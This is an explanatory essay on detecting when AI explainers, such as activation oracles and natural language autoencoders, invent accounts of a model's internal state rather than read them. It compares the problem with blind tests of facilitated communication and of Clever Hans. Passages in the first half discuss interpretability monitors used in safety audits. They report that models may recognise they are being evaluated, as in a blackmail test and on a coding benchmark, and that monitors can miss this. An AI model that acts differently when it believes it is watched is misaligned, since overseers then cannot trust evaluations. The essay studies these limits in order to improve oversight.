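# Detecting when an AI explainer is authoring content rather than reporting it

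## What it means for an AI explainer to report or to author

An AI explainer is a language model that describes another AI model's internal state, how that model reasoned, or what a human user wants but has not said. Developers and safety researchers use these descriptions because such things are hard to inspect directly, which also makes it hard to tell whether an explainer based its description on what it was describing or made it up from prior knowledge.

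Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, illustrate the problem with a person called Alice. One language model reads a text that mentions her and computes activations, the lists of numbers in which a neural network holds its intermediate results. A researcher copies some of those numbers into a second language model and asks which country Alice comes from. Suppose the second model correctly answers "Norway". It could give that answer in either of two ways. The first model may have learned that Alice is Norwegian, and the second model may have read that fact from the numbers. Or the numbers may have carried little more than the name "Alice", and the second model may have filled in the country from its own training.

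The model that read about Alice is the source (papers on reading activations usually call it the target model), and the model that answered is the explainer. An explainer is reporting when its account depends on the source's actual state, so that a different state would have led to a different account. It is authoring when it takes content from its own knowledge, the context or a guess and attributes it to the source. For example, if the source has wrongly learned that Alice is Portuguese, an explainer that is reporting will answer "Portugal", while one that is authoring will still answer "Norway".

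These definitions fit single claims better than whole answers. An explainer that supplies the country on its own still has to get the name from somewhere, and if the text had been about Bob, the answer would probably have changed. Such an explainer reports the name and authors the nationality. Li and colleagues allow for mixtures like this. They ask whether any of the content is privileged information, meaning information that an observer can get from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. Alice's name was in the text, so only the country could have been privileged.

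### The explainers in use

Explainers that put activations into words, as in Alice's case, are called activation verbalisers. Some of them, known as activation oracles, answer a question about the activation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. Others, such as the natural language autoencoder (NLA), take no question and write a description. The NLA's makers train the verbaliser together with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used NLAs in safety audits before releasing new models. Demand for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking"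 when it acted, and that newer models do more of this thinking without writing it down.

Explainers that summarize reasoning work from text instead. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and when a provider hides that chain, users see a summary of it. Other explainers state a user's intent, so their source is a person. For example, an assistant or agent that receives a vague request may spell out what the user wants before it acts.

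### Confabulation, error and plausibility

Confabulation, a term from neuropsychology, is a false or ungrounded account given with no intent to deceive. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who confidently give sensible reasons for their behaviour that are not the real ones. These patients believe what they say and, unlike liars, have no true account to hold back.

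An explainer can make an ordinary error, such as misreading a faint signal, and still be reporting, though poorly, because its account varies with the signal. In the same way, a thermometer that reads two degrees high still goes up when the room gets warmer. Confabulation is more like guessing the temperature from the month without looking at the thermometer.

Omission also differs from authoring, because it leaves an account incomplete without making it false. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a clear case in a test that gives Claude Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote explicitly that it suspected a test, but the NLA's accounts showed that suspicion less often than the model's own text did. This seems to be mainly because the researchers sampled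 only 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from responses thousands of tokens long, though even the accounts of tokens right next to the written suspicion left it out.

Real accounts tend to mix content read from the activation with invented content, sometimes within one sentence. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's account is right that the passage gives a person's actual full name, but the three names it offers, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, are all wrong. Two of the surnames end much as "Grizzell" does, which may be a trace of something in the activation.

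Lek and colleagues count a claim as confabulated if the source text contradicts it or does not support it. This rule is workable, but it is an imperfect test of authorship because it accepts lucky guesses that match the text and rejects correct claims about the model's inner state that the text does not address.

An account can be true and still authored, because the explainer may have guessed correctly. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats which activation an account came from and whether the account is true as separate questions, and points out that an account of one activation may happen to be true of another. At the extreme, a statement like "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is by −log μ, where μ is the share of activations of which the claim is true. A claim true of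 every activation scores zero, while a claim true of one in a thousand scores about 6.9, using natural logarithms. An explainer could make the zero-scoring claim without reading any activation and never be wrong. A high score doesn't prove that the explainer read the activation, however, since a guess can also be specific.

How convincing an account sounds is separate from how faithful it is, meaning how closely it matches what happened in the source. Chacón Sartori had a language model choose compiler settings to make programs run faster and state why each change would help. The changes worked 72% of the time, but the stated reasons matched the measurements only 41% of the time. On one program, the model's orderly reasoning attributed the gains to fewer cache misses (occasions when the processor fails to find data in its fast memory), but the measured miss rate hardly moved from 22.2%. These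 were explanations of hardware, not of a model's thoughts, and Chacón Sartori's measure of a correct reason is rough, but researchers can check explanations of hardware by measuring it directly.

An explainer's confidence also does not help much in telling whether it is reporting or authoring. In an example from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle gave 100% confidence for both answers shown.

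### How an explainer can be right without reading

The simplest way for an explainer to get a right answer is to use the text that the source was given. Li and colleagues tested this with factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They gave Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the source's text and the question but no activations, and it got 64% right on average. The same model, trained as a verbaliser and supplied with activations, also got 64%. A second model, Ministral, got 68% from the text alone and 61% with activations.

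An explainer that isn't shown the text can still answer from it, because the activations encode the text. Li and colleagues trained a model to rebuild the source's text from its activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the rebuilt text. This two-step method scored 82% on the currency questions, against 79% for the verbaliser, and it came close to the verbaliser or did better on most of the other questions.

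Such an explainer needs to recover the text and combine it with knowledge that both models picked up in training. For example, if the text mentions the United States, any language model can name the dollar as the country's currency. The verbalisers may still have used the source model's knowledge, but a high score on these questions is not evidence that they did.

Shared knowledge includes stereotypes. Li and colleagues also invented people whose countries and tastes fitted their names. A model that had never come across these people still got the country right 36% of the time from the text of the question alone.

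The wording of a question can also reveal the answer, or at least narrow it down. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA's accounts had described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, though nobody had asked about Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is stronger evidence than a "yes" from an activation oracle would have been. The question "does the model think the user is Russian?" already gives the oracle a plausible answer.

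Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured how much the wording of a question matters. Jo asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo then took activations from 16 responses that recommended walking, at the words of the recommendation, so that the activations contained the answer. An activation oracle got 2 of the 16 right when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and 11 of the same 16 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

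Guessing may not explain the whole gain. Jo suspects that the open question was unlike anything in the oracle's training, so the closed question may have helped the oracle to read. But guessing is also much easier when a question has only two possible answers, and the score alone cannot separate the two effects.

The base rate, how often an explainer gives a certain answer when there is nothing to find, helps to separate reporting from authoring. Jo asked the oracle the walk-or-drive question using activations from unrelated prompts, on topics such as philosophy and recipes, and it answered "drive" 19 times out of 23. A "drive" answer from this oracle about a real case is therefore weak evidence, whereas "walk" in 11 of 16 cases is well above its base rate. The numbers are small, but the check is easy to run and changes how one reads every result. The order of the options can also bias the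 answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses both orders and averages the results.

An explainer that gets many tries can also benefit from base rates. Patchscopes, one method that Li and colleagues tested, inserts the activation at each layer of the explainer in turn, producing one answer per layer, and counts as correct if any of the answers is right. On invented people whose tastes no longer had any connection with their names, it still named the favourite sport correctly 24% of the time and the favourite board game 27% of the time. A model given only the text and a single try was right 3% and 0% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of well-known sports and board games.

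### Claims about the text, the state and the process

Whether anyone can detect that an explainer is authoring depends on what its claim is about. In the Russian case, an account might include a claim about the input text (the prompt mentions vodka), a claim about the model's internal state (the model represented the user as a Russian speaker), and a claim about the process (this representation led the model to reply in Russian). Denamganaï makes much the same distinctions and counts a model's plans and intentions as part of the process.

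Only claims about the text can be checked directly against it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an example in which the NLA, in its account of a rhyme about a carrot, quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone with the transcript can see that the prompt did not contain those words.

No such transcript exists for the internal state. A researcher has every number in the activation but no independent way to tell what the numbers mean. In NLA accounts for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, Anthropic found signs that Claude believed it was being evaluated. There is no record of what Claude believed on those problems, so researchers can't check that figure. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when nobody can look up the right answer.

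Indirect evidence is still possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and signs of suspicion in the accounts tended to become rarer, as expected if the accounts follow the model's belief. They add that this supports the claim that the measure moves in the right direction, but not that its level is accurate.

Claims about process are even harder to verify, because a model may represent something that plays no part in what it does next. The evidence has to come from experiments that change something, or from the model's history. In the Russian case, researchers swapped "vodka" for "champagne" and the model still replied in Russian, so the word was not the trigger. They later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. This makes the NLA's account much more believable,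 but the evidence had to come from outside the NLA.

As Denamganaï points out, an overseer who already has the transcript can gain only from claims that the transcript leaves open. Those claims can't be checked against the transcript. Anthropic warns that invention could extend to claims about internal reasoning, so an explainer's errors about the text are a reason to suspect those claims too. But Denamganaï notes that an explainer might do either better or worse on them, so its error rate on the text should not be used as an estimate for the rest.

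An experimenter can get around this problem by deciding in advance which facts the source and the explainer each have. If the experimenter has taught the source that Alice is Portuguese, and the explainer has had no chance to learn it, the answer "Portugal" is hard to attribute to guessing, at least when the explainer also answers correctly for many other such people. Psychologists used this method in the 1990s to test facilitated communication, in which a helper supported a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. They wanted to find out which of the two was producing the words.

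## The blind tests of facilitated communication

Facilitated communication (FC) is a method of helping people with little or no speech to type. Many of them are autistic or have an intellectual disability. A helper, the facilitator, supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard or printed board. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* (Heyworth, Chan and Lawson, 2022) describes support that ranges from steadying the hand to a touch on the shoulder or sitting nearby, and also includes encouragement and help with attention.

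Rosemary Crossley, an Australian educator, developed the method at a Melbourne hospital in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Rethinking Communication and Consciousness* (Weiler and Woollacott, 2025) reports that the method reached the United States in the late 1980s and spread quickly in the early 1990s, largely through the efforts of Douglas Biklen at Syracuse University.

Supporters of facilitated communication had a reason to expect it to work. *Facilitated Communication Training* (Wilson, de Jonge and colleagues, 2014) explains that some people have dyspraxia, a difficulty in organizing movements into purposeful actions. They may do badly at speech and at standard intelligence tests while understanding far more than anyone realizes. With a facilitator's hand to steady them, they might be able to point to the right letter, and the facilitator could then gradually reduce the support until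 they typed alone.

People diagnosed with severe intellectual disability appeared to type full sentences and hold conversations, and parents believed they were hearing from a son or daughter for the first time. *Controlled Studies*, an annotated list on a website critical of facilitated communication, includes a case in which typed messages accused a father of sexual abuse. The authorities barred him from contact with his son for six months. Calculator and Hatch (1995) then tested the son and found that his correct answers depended on what the facilitator knew.

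### Why watching could not settle who was writing

An observer of FC sees a finger moving towards a key, and either the person or the facilitator could be moving it. Fluent typing would be expected if the person has found a way to communicate, but also if the facilitator, who can spell, is guiding the hand.

Biklen and colleagues argued in 1991 that they could tell who was writing from unusual typing errors, phonetic spellings, odd phrases, distinctive movements, different levels of independence and information that the facilitator was not thought to know. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in facilitated communication*, reply that odd spellings and phrases could come from two people typing with one hand. They accept that information unknown to the facilitator would be important evidence, but only if somebody controls what the facilitator knows.

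The families whom Wilson and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons for believing. One family member was persuaded because the FC user had told a facilitator "things that were right that she couldn't possibly know". A mother who facilitated her own daughter was convinced when she felt the daughter's hand move. These reasons are understandable, but nobody had recorded what the facilitators had already heard or could guess. The mother may well have felt a real movement, but her daughter's hand could have moved without her daughter choosing the letter.

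Saloviita and colleagues found that, among studies published after 1999, every controlled test went against FC and every observational study without controls supported it. This pattern makes sense if the facilitators were supplying the answers, because they usually know the answers in ordinary use.

### The screen test at O.D. Heck

In *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication* (1993), Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues found a way to separate what the facilitator knew from what the person being facilitated knew. They worked at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, where staff had begun using FC in 1991. They expected the experiment to provide at least some objective evidence that the communications were valid. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on the same critical website, describes their method.

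Twelve autistic clients and nine facilitators took part. The researchers chose the centre's most competent FC users, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. They also chose facilitators who firmly believed in the method. The facilitators explained the study's purpose to the clients, including that it would show others that the words were the clients' own. All 12 clients agreed through FC. Because the study was testing whether FC was valid, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

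The task was to type the name of a familiar object in a picture, or to describe it. A screen prevented the facilitator from seeing the client's picture. The researchers used several arrangements:

- In a blind condition, only the client saw a picture and typed with the facilitator's support.
- In an unassisted condition, the client saw a picture and typed without physical contact, though the facilitator could still offer spoken encouragement.
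- In a matched condition, the client and the facilitator each saw the same picture.
- In a conflict condition, each saw a different picture.

(The client here is the source and the facilitator the explainer, and the same arrangements can serve for AI.)

The researchers let clients get used to the room beforehand, kept the sessions short and gave breaks when someone seemed inattentive or agitated. Judges unfamiliar with FC scored the answers. In 180 trials they found no clearly correct response to the client's own card. That count seems to leave out the matched trials, since Saloviita and colleagues report that pairs typed the right name when both had seen the same picture.

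Clients kept typing when the facilitator lacked the answer. Some responses were unintelligible, and others were properly spelled words unrelated to the client's picture. In the conflict condition, the only pictures named correctly were ones that the facilitator had seen and the client had not.

Those names are much stronger evidence about authorship than the failures are. A client might fail in the blind condition because of nerves, a poor night's sleep, trouble finding the word or not recognizing the object. The unassisted condition does not rule these out, because the clients could not do the task alone either. One could conclude from the failures alone that FC had not worked that day, but not that somebody else was writing.

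In the conflict condition, the client and the facilitator see different pictures, so a wrong answer can be evidence about where the answer came from. Suppose the client sees a shoe, the facilitator sees a cup, and the typed word is "cup". A nervous client might type nothing or a wrong word, but could name the picture hidden behind the screen only by luck. A client who typed the name of one of 20 everyday objects at random would match the facilitator's picture about one time in 20. The chance of three matches in three trials would be 1 in 8,000.

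The experiment tested who produced certain typed words, so its results don't show that the clients had nothing to say or understood little. A person whose facilitator is writing may have a great deal to express. The facilitators were not dishonest. They appear to have had no idea that they were choosing the words, and the results devastated them.

### Pictures, activities and false information

In *An experimental analysis of facilitated communication*, Montee, Miltenberger and Wittrock (1995) asked people to describe activities they had just taken part in as well as to name pictures, because naming a picture on demand is not much like conversation. Seven clients worked with five familiar facilitators in a natural setting.

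In both the picture and activity tasks, the facilitator had the same information as the client, no information, or false information. The typing was correct when the facilitator had the right information, and there was no valid communication without it. When the researchers had misinformed the facilitator, the false picture or activity appeared in the typing.

This last arrangement is also a conflict condition, but using an activity brings it closer to real life. It is common for a facilitator to hear something untrue about a client's morning, and the facilitator might well type it as the client's own recollection. Weiler and Woollacott, who are sympathetic to newer methods of assisted spelling, also cite the experiment as a case where people spelled information that only the facilitator had.

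Hudson, Melita and Arnold had run a similar test using questions in 1993, in a case where FC had led to allegations of abuse. The client and the facilitator wore headphones and heard questions separately. According to *Controlled Studies*, the correct answers matched the questions the facilitator had heard.

### Eleven pupils in Finland

By 2014 the main complaints about such experiments were that they were artificial and that failures in a few selected cases could not show that FC never worked. Saloviita and colleagues tried to address both. They tested all 11 children who used FC at the only two schools in a Finnish city known to use it regularly. The children were 7 to 15 years old and had used FC for one to three years. School staff considered six of the children to have normal or superior intelligence, based on what the children typed.

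The schools' speech therapist, who already knew the children, gave the tests, mostly in her usual room. While the child looked at the material, the researchers either held it out of the facilitator's sight or asked the facilitator to close their eyes. They used no screen. They stopped when a child or facilitator seemed uncomfortable. Out of concern for one pupil's mother, who valued the typed messages highly, they excused that child from most of the tests.

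In a pilot, before the blind tests proper, a boy asked why he did not facilitate with everyone typed, in faultless Finnish, that not everyone could do it and that he wanted to be sure of being understood correctly. The main tests gave these results:

| Task | What the facilitator had | Correct or partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Naming less familiar objects | Saw the object | 33 of 36 |
| Naming familiar objects | Did not see the object | 1 of 41 |
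| Naming familiar objects again | Saw the object | 30 of 36 |
| Naming pictures | Saw different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | Saw one loosely related word | 0 of 35 |
| Reading and typing words | Saw the same words | 18 of 28 |
| Reading and typing words | Saw different words | 2 of 72 |
| Typing one's own name | Could not see the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

In total, 81 of 100 answers were correct when the facilitator knew the answer and could see the keyboard, and 3 of 190 were correct otherwise. Nearly all the objects in the blind test were ones the children then "named" with 83% accuracy, so they were not too hard.

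The reading test is the most informative because it mixed matched and conflict trials and ran both the same way. The facilitator closed their eyes while the child read a slip of paper, then got a slip of their own. When both slips had the same words, those words appeared 64% of the time. When the slips differed, the child's words appeared 3% of the time and the facilitator's 49%. The child's words thus almost disappeared when the facilitator had different ones. Changing what the child read made only a modest difference to how often the facilitator's words appeared, and with so few trials that difference could be chance.

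In the description task, the facilitator had a single word that loosely fitted the picture. For a picture of a sleeping rabbit, the word was "sleeps". Four of the children's typed answers included "sleeps" and four included "girl", but none mentioned a rabbit. One described a girl sleeping in bed at night. The facilitators seem to have used the word they had and filled in the rest, much as an AI explainer may take a name from an activation and add a nationality.

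The O.D. Heck experiment had lacked a positive control, meaning a separate check that the person has the information and can express it. Two children provided one. A ten-year-old girl, shown a picture of a teddy bear eating honey, typed alone with all ten fingers that the teddy was eating honey. With a facilitator's support, the result was "ollo illoillo oppi". A boy who could write his name correctly with a pen produced "gåujy" when a facilitator with closed eyes supported his hand. These two children did not fail under FC because they didn't know the answer. The method was interfering with communication they already had.

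The name-writing test is weaker evidence than the other tests, because someone who needed a facilitator's help to hit the keys might fail when the facilitator could not see the keyboard. Stronger evidence came when the researcher quietly turned the keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the others kept tapping on the blank side with their facilitators.

The three successes are weak evidence. One was "pocketknife", an object that the facilitator had seen in earlier tests, and the same answer had just been given for a ball. The other two were common words, "boy" and "watch", which might have come from luck or peeking. The experiment was limited by relying on closed eyes rather than a screen, but peeking would have made the blind scores too high. The scorers knew which condition each answer came from, but an independent scorer who did not know the conditions marked about a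 quarter of the answers and agreed with the original scores 99% of the time.

Schlosser and colleagues (2014) reviewed the literature in *Facilitated communication and authorship* for an international society concerned with communication aids. They divided the evidence into experiments on authorship, quantitative descriptions of the typed output, qualitative descriptions, and anecdotes, and used only the experiments to decide who was writing. They concluded that the evidence for facilitator control was unequivocal and that facilitated communication had no validity. Even a careful description of what a pair typed cannot show which of them wrote it, although supporters object to leaving out the other evidence.

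After the Finnish researchers reported their results, the special school stopped using FC and the other school carried on.

### Objections to the tests

Biklen and others argued that controlled tests are unnatural and make people anxious. A test may also feel like an accusation. Someone who has waited years to be heard and then has to prove that the words are theirs could reasonably lose trust in the tester and give up.

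Critics reply that researchers took great care over anxiety. Montee and colleagues ended sessions when clients seemed anxious, and concluded that anxiety did not explain the failures. Comparing conditions within a session gives a better reply. Anxiety about being tested should also lower scores in matched trials, yet children in the Finnish reading test did far better on those, under the same procedure and with the same person. Anxiety also doesn't explain why the facilitator's word should appear.

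The ethical part of the objection does not depend on test scores. People who speak do not have to pass an authorship test before others listen to them. Wheeler and colleagues answered that treating a facilitator's words as a client's preferences undermines planning centred on that client. If the words are the facilitator's, they can override the person's own wishes about where to live or which medicine to take. Physical resistance is also a kind of communication, and four of the Finnish pupils sometimes appeared to resist facilitation by force, spitting or kicking.

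**Finding the word.** Biklen suggested that some people know what they see but cannot produce the exact word on command. Saloviita and colleagues accepted approximate spellings and related words, and they included the description task so that no particular word was necessary. Scores did not improve. Vazquez (1995) tested the idea with three autistic people over five months, using a game, and found no typing independent of facilitator cues. In one trial a person saw a banana, and the typed description was "little green garbage truck", which shows that words were produced but were unrelated to the banana. For a word-finding problem to explain the results, it would also have to disappear whenever the facilitator knew the word.

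Wilson and colleagues report a different objection, that facilitators need skill to understand and respond to each person, so blinding them may disrupt the support being tested. This objection has some force against the Finnish name-writing test but little against a test where a screen hides only a picture, because the facilitator can still see the client and the keyboard and support the hand as usual.

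The most serious challenge to the blind tests came from experiments in which FC users passed. Wilson and colleagues describe the results of controlled studies as mixed, and cite Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) among researchers who found that rehearsal helps. On this account, users who practised the test procedure became able to convey information that their facilitators did not have. If so, a one-off test could miss a real ability in someone who had not practised.

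Mostert (2001), in *Facilitated communication since 1995*, reviewed the studies of that period and, by Saloviita and colleagues' account, found no support for FC in controlled tests in which the facilitator lacked the information. In an earlier experiment, Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 autistic people before and after 20 hours of training, with facilitators who could not see or hear the questions. None of the participants showed unexpected literacy, even after the training.

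Practice can also help the facilitator instead of the client, because facilitators who take part in many trials may learn which answers are likely. In an experiment by Cabay (1994), facilitators knew the pool of items but not which one the client had, and 19% of the answers were still correct. A score that rises after rehearsal should therefore be compared with what a facilitator could achieve by guessing, preferably on new items.

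Apparent successes have not always lasted. Simon, Toll and Whitehair (1994) had students take part in school activities and gave facilitators either accurate or inaccurate information about them. Two of the seven students seemed to communicate something the facilitator did not know. The researchers retested one of the two for a 1996 paper and found no valid communication through FC, but the student scored 100% by exchanging pictures and preferred that method. *Controlled Studies* lists a few other possible successes, such as two of eight participants in one experiment and three of 18 in another, but describes them as questionable or open to other explanations. Its compilers oppose FC, so their summaries are not neutral. Still, a few doubtful successes are not a good reason to trust the messages produced by any particular facilitator and user.

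**Telepathy.** Weiler and Woollacott suggest that answers matching the facilitator's picture could be signs of telepathy. A conflict condition can't show how the information travelled. But even if they are right, the content came from the facilitator, so a reader would be wrong to take it as the client's own account.

### Letterboards without touch

In newer methods, such as the rapid prompting method (RPM) and Spelling to Communicate (S2C), the facilitator doesn't hold the person's hand. Instead, the facilitator usually holds up a letterboard or tablet and gives prompts while the person points to letters. This removes the most direct way to steer a finger, but the facilitator could still influence the spelling through small movements of the board, gestures and the choice of when to accept a letter. The 1990s experiments give a reason for caution about these newer methods but didn't test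 them.

The best-known evidence in favour comes from *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine nonspeaking autistic people wore head-mounted eye trackers while they used a letterboard that an assistant held. They pointed to about one letter per second and usually looked at a letter before pointing to it, which Jaswal and colleagues took as evidence that the participants were choosing the letters. By contrast, none of the Finnish pupils kept a steady gaze on the keyboard during FC.

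Looking at a letter before pointing to it makes it unlikely that an assistant was moving the person's passive finger. But a person who follows a cue to a letter would also look at it first. To find out whether the person is choosing the letters or following cues, one would have to test whether they can spell out something the assistant does not know. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that Jaswal avoided such a test because an unfamiliar experiment might make participants anxious. Katharine Beals, a critic of the method, asks why wearing eye-tracking headgear would not make them anxious too.

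Grayson and colleagues (2012) found a loose but statistically significant relation between where an FC user looked and where they pointed, and took this as evidence that the user was the author. But the same person had failed formal tests of passing on information, which distinguish the user's authorship from the facilitator's.

Reviewers have looked twice for direct tests of authorship in the newer methods. *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder* (Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues, 2019) found no study that met its criteria. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) required an experiment that controlled what the facilitator and the speller each knew. The reviewers read 25 of more than 5,800 records in full, and none qualified.

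In a reply printed in full in the Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026), Jaswal argues that the criteria guaranteed an empty result. He compares the review to asking whether six-month-old babies understand that hidden objects still exist, but counting only recent studies of whether they reach for them. Other methods have long shown that babies this age do understand it. The newsletter adds that the reviewers predicted in their registered plan that they would find few or no eligible studies.

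An empty review can establish little. Schlosser and others acknowledged in 2019, according to The Transmitter's *Rapid prompting method*, that a lack of evidence does not mean the method is ineffective. But the comparison with babies works only if the other methods can show whose knowledge is in the messages. Eye movements and writing style can show that a speller is attentive or that the messages have a consistent character, but they can't show whose knowledge it is unless someone also controls what the assistant knows.

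The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* describes one experiment, due to appear in 2018, that used both blinded and unblinded trials and found no evidence of authentic communication. The study can't support a general conclusion, because it involved only one mother and son and the journal withdrew it before publication, after the mother revoked her consent over a concern about their privacy.

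Supporters put more weight on people who went on to type by themselves. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (2026), Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues write that they know nonspeaking autistic people who now type independently and who partly credit the assisted methods that taught them. *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication* (2026), by Beals and other critics, challenged the commentary, and Jaswal and colleagues replied in *Independent typers exist* (2026).

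Typing with nobody holding the board or giving cues is good evidence that the person is the one writing now. It doesn't show who wrote the earlier, assisted messages, or whether the person learned to write through the assistance. The Finnish boy who could write his own name had learned basic reading and writing after about a year of FC, and Saloviita and colleagues could not tell what part FC had played. His facilitated typing in the blind tests still did not convey what he knew.

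The practical disagreement is now about whether to run blind tests at all. The National Autism Center (2026) said in a June position statement that independent authorship is not established for S2C, RPM or FC. Some advocates consider message-passing tests unethical, and Jaswal and colleagues do not want more of them at this stage. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited their commentary, believes that some autistic people may benefit from assisted spelling and wants to see several research methods used. He also told The Transmitter that message passing is a very reasonable way to check independence, provided researchers test enough people to find out whether it works for some and not for others.

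## Experiments in which people author answers without knowing it

The blind tests traced the words to the facilitators but did not explain how someone could write whole sentences without noticing. ScienceNordic's *Ouija board study highlights ineffective treatment for autism* describes Janyce Boynton, an American facilitator who in 1992 helped a student type accusations of abuse against her parents. Boynton was completely convinced that the words were the student's until a test with hidden pictures made her doubt it.

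Psychologists have studied how people author answers without knowing it by running sessions in which the helper has the information needed to answer and the supposed speaker does not. In this explainer-only condition, a correct answer can come only from the helper or from luck. The researchers can then ask the helper who produced the answer.

### Clever Hans

In an early case from 1904, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present was supposed to know it. He alternated them because a tired or confused horse would do badly on both kinds.

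When Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, the horse tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when he didn't. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the same problems and knew the sums, he got 29 of 31 right.

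Hans spelled by tapping out the positions of letters in a table. In one test Pfungst knew where to find only "a" and "s", and those were the only letters that Hans got right. Pfungst also asked several times how many angles a hexagon has while different numbers came into his mind, and Hans tapped 6, then 2, then 27. Hans's answers followed what the questioner was thinking, even when that was wrong.

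The horse was reacting to the questioner's movements. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 2 of 35 trials when he couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of trials when he could. The questioners didn't know they were giving signs. Pfungst himself worked successfully with Hans for some time before he discovered that he was giving them too. According to *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003), von Osten went on denying his influence even after hearing the explanation.

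Pfungst's blinding was imperfect. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby, knew the answers, and could have cued him just as a questioner could.

### An invented life story

Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, set up a similar situation with FC. They taught the method to 40 college students using a commercial training video, then asked each student to facilitate for a woman who, they said, had a developmental disability and could not speak. She was in fact a confederate, someone secretly working with the researchers.

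The students had read a one-page biography of this woman, whom the researchers called Jackie. According to The Daily Texan, a student newspaper, the researchers had made up the biography. They changed it for every session and kept it from the confederate.

All 40 students produced typed answers that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited her entirely. 89% of them produced answers that matched information they had received, most of which she did not know. Luck might explain an occasional match with an invented detail, but not this many.

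Because the confederate knew nothing about Jackie's life, this experiment rules out an explanation that was always possible in tests of real FC users, that the person had something to say and the test prevented them from saying it. The experiment also shows that a helper can make this mistake without years of practice or a personal attachment. Telling students about the controversy over FC did not affect their responses.

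Experienced facilitators can make the same mistake. *Articles about the Ideomotor Response and FC*, an annotated list on a website critical of the method, includes a classroom experiment by Kerrin and colleagues (1998). Autistic pupils answered more accurately when their facilitator, a speech therapist, could see, although she did not think she was influencing them.

Burgess and colleagues also gave their students a test with a pendulum. People who hold a weight on a string and think about it swinging often set it in motion without meaning to, which psychologists call an ideomotor movement. The students' responses with the pendulum correlated significantly with their responses as facilitators. Burgess and colleagues concluded that FC is a kind of automatic writing, like spelling with a Ouija board, in which players rest their fingers on a pointer that seems to move by itself.

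The correlation makes it plausible that unintended movements play a part, but it doesn't show that they can produce a paragraph. Wegner and colleagues doubt that they can, because ideomotor movements tend to be small and brief. A former facilitator makes a similar point in *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* and adds that facilitators have less attention for their own behaviour because they are also holding the board, calling out letters and asking questions.

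Wegner and colleagues suggest that facilitators choose letters in the ordinary way, using what they know, and are mistaken only about who chose them. Their five experiments examined how facilitators' knowledge gets into the answers and why facilitators credit someone else.

### Trying not to use what one knows

FC trainers tell facilitators not to influence the typing. To test whether people can keep their knowledge out of an answer in a simpler task, Wegner and colleagues asked 64 Harvard students yes/no questions and told them to answer as randomly as possible. Twenty questions were easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and eight were hard, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. Half the correct answers were "yes", so someone answering randomly would get about 50% right on both kinds.

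The students got 54% of the hard questions right but 82% of the easy ones. They had some idea that this was happening, estimating on average that they had answered 70% of all the questions correctly, when the true figure was 74%.

To check whether participants had not tried hard enough to answer randomly, the researchers explained the task more fully to another 16 people, suggested that they flip a coin in their heads, and held a five-minute discussion about it. This group still got 64% of the easy questions right. People waiting for trains at a Boston station got 90%, so the effect is not limited to Harvard students who want to be correct.

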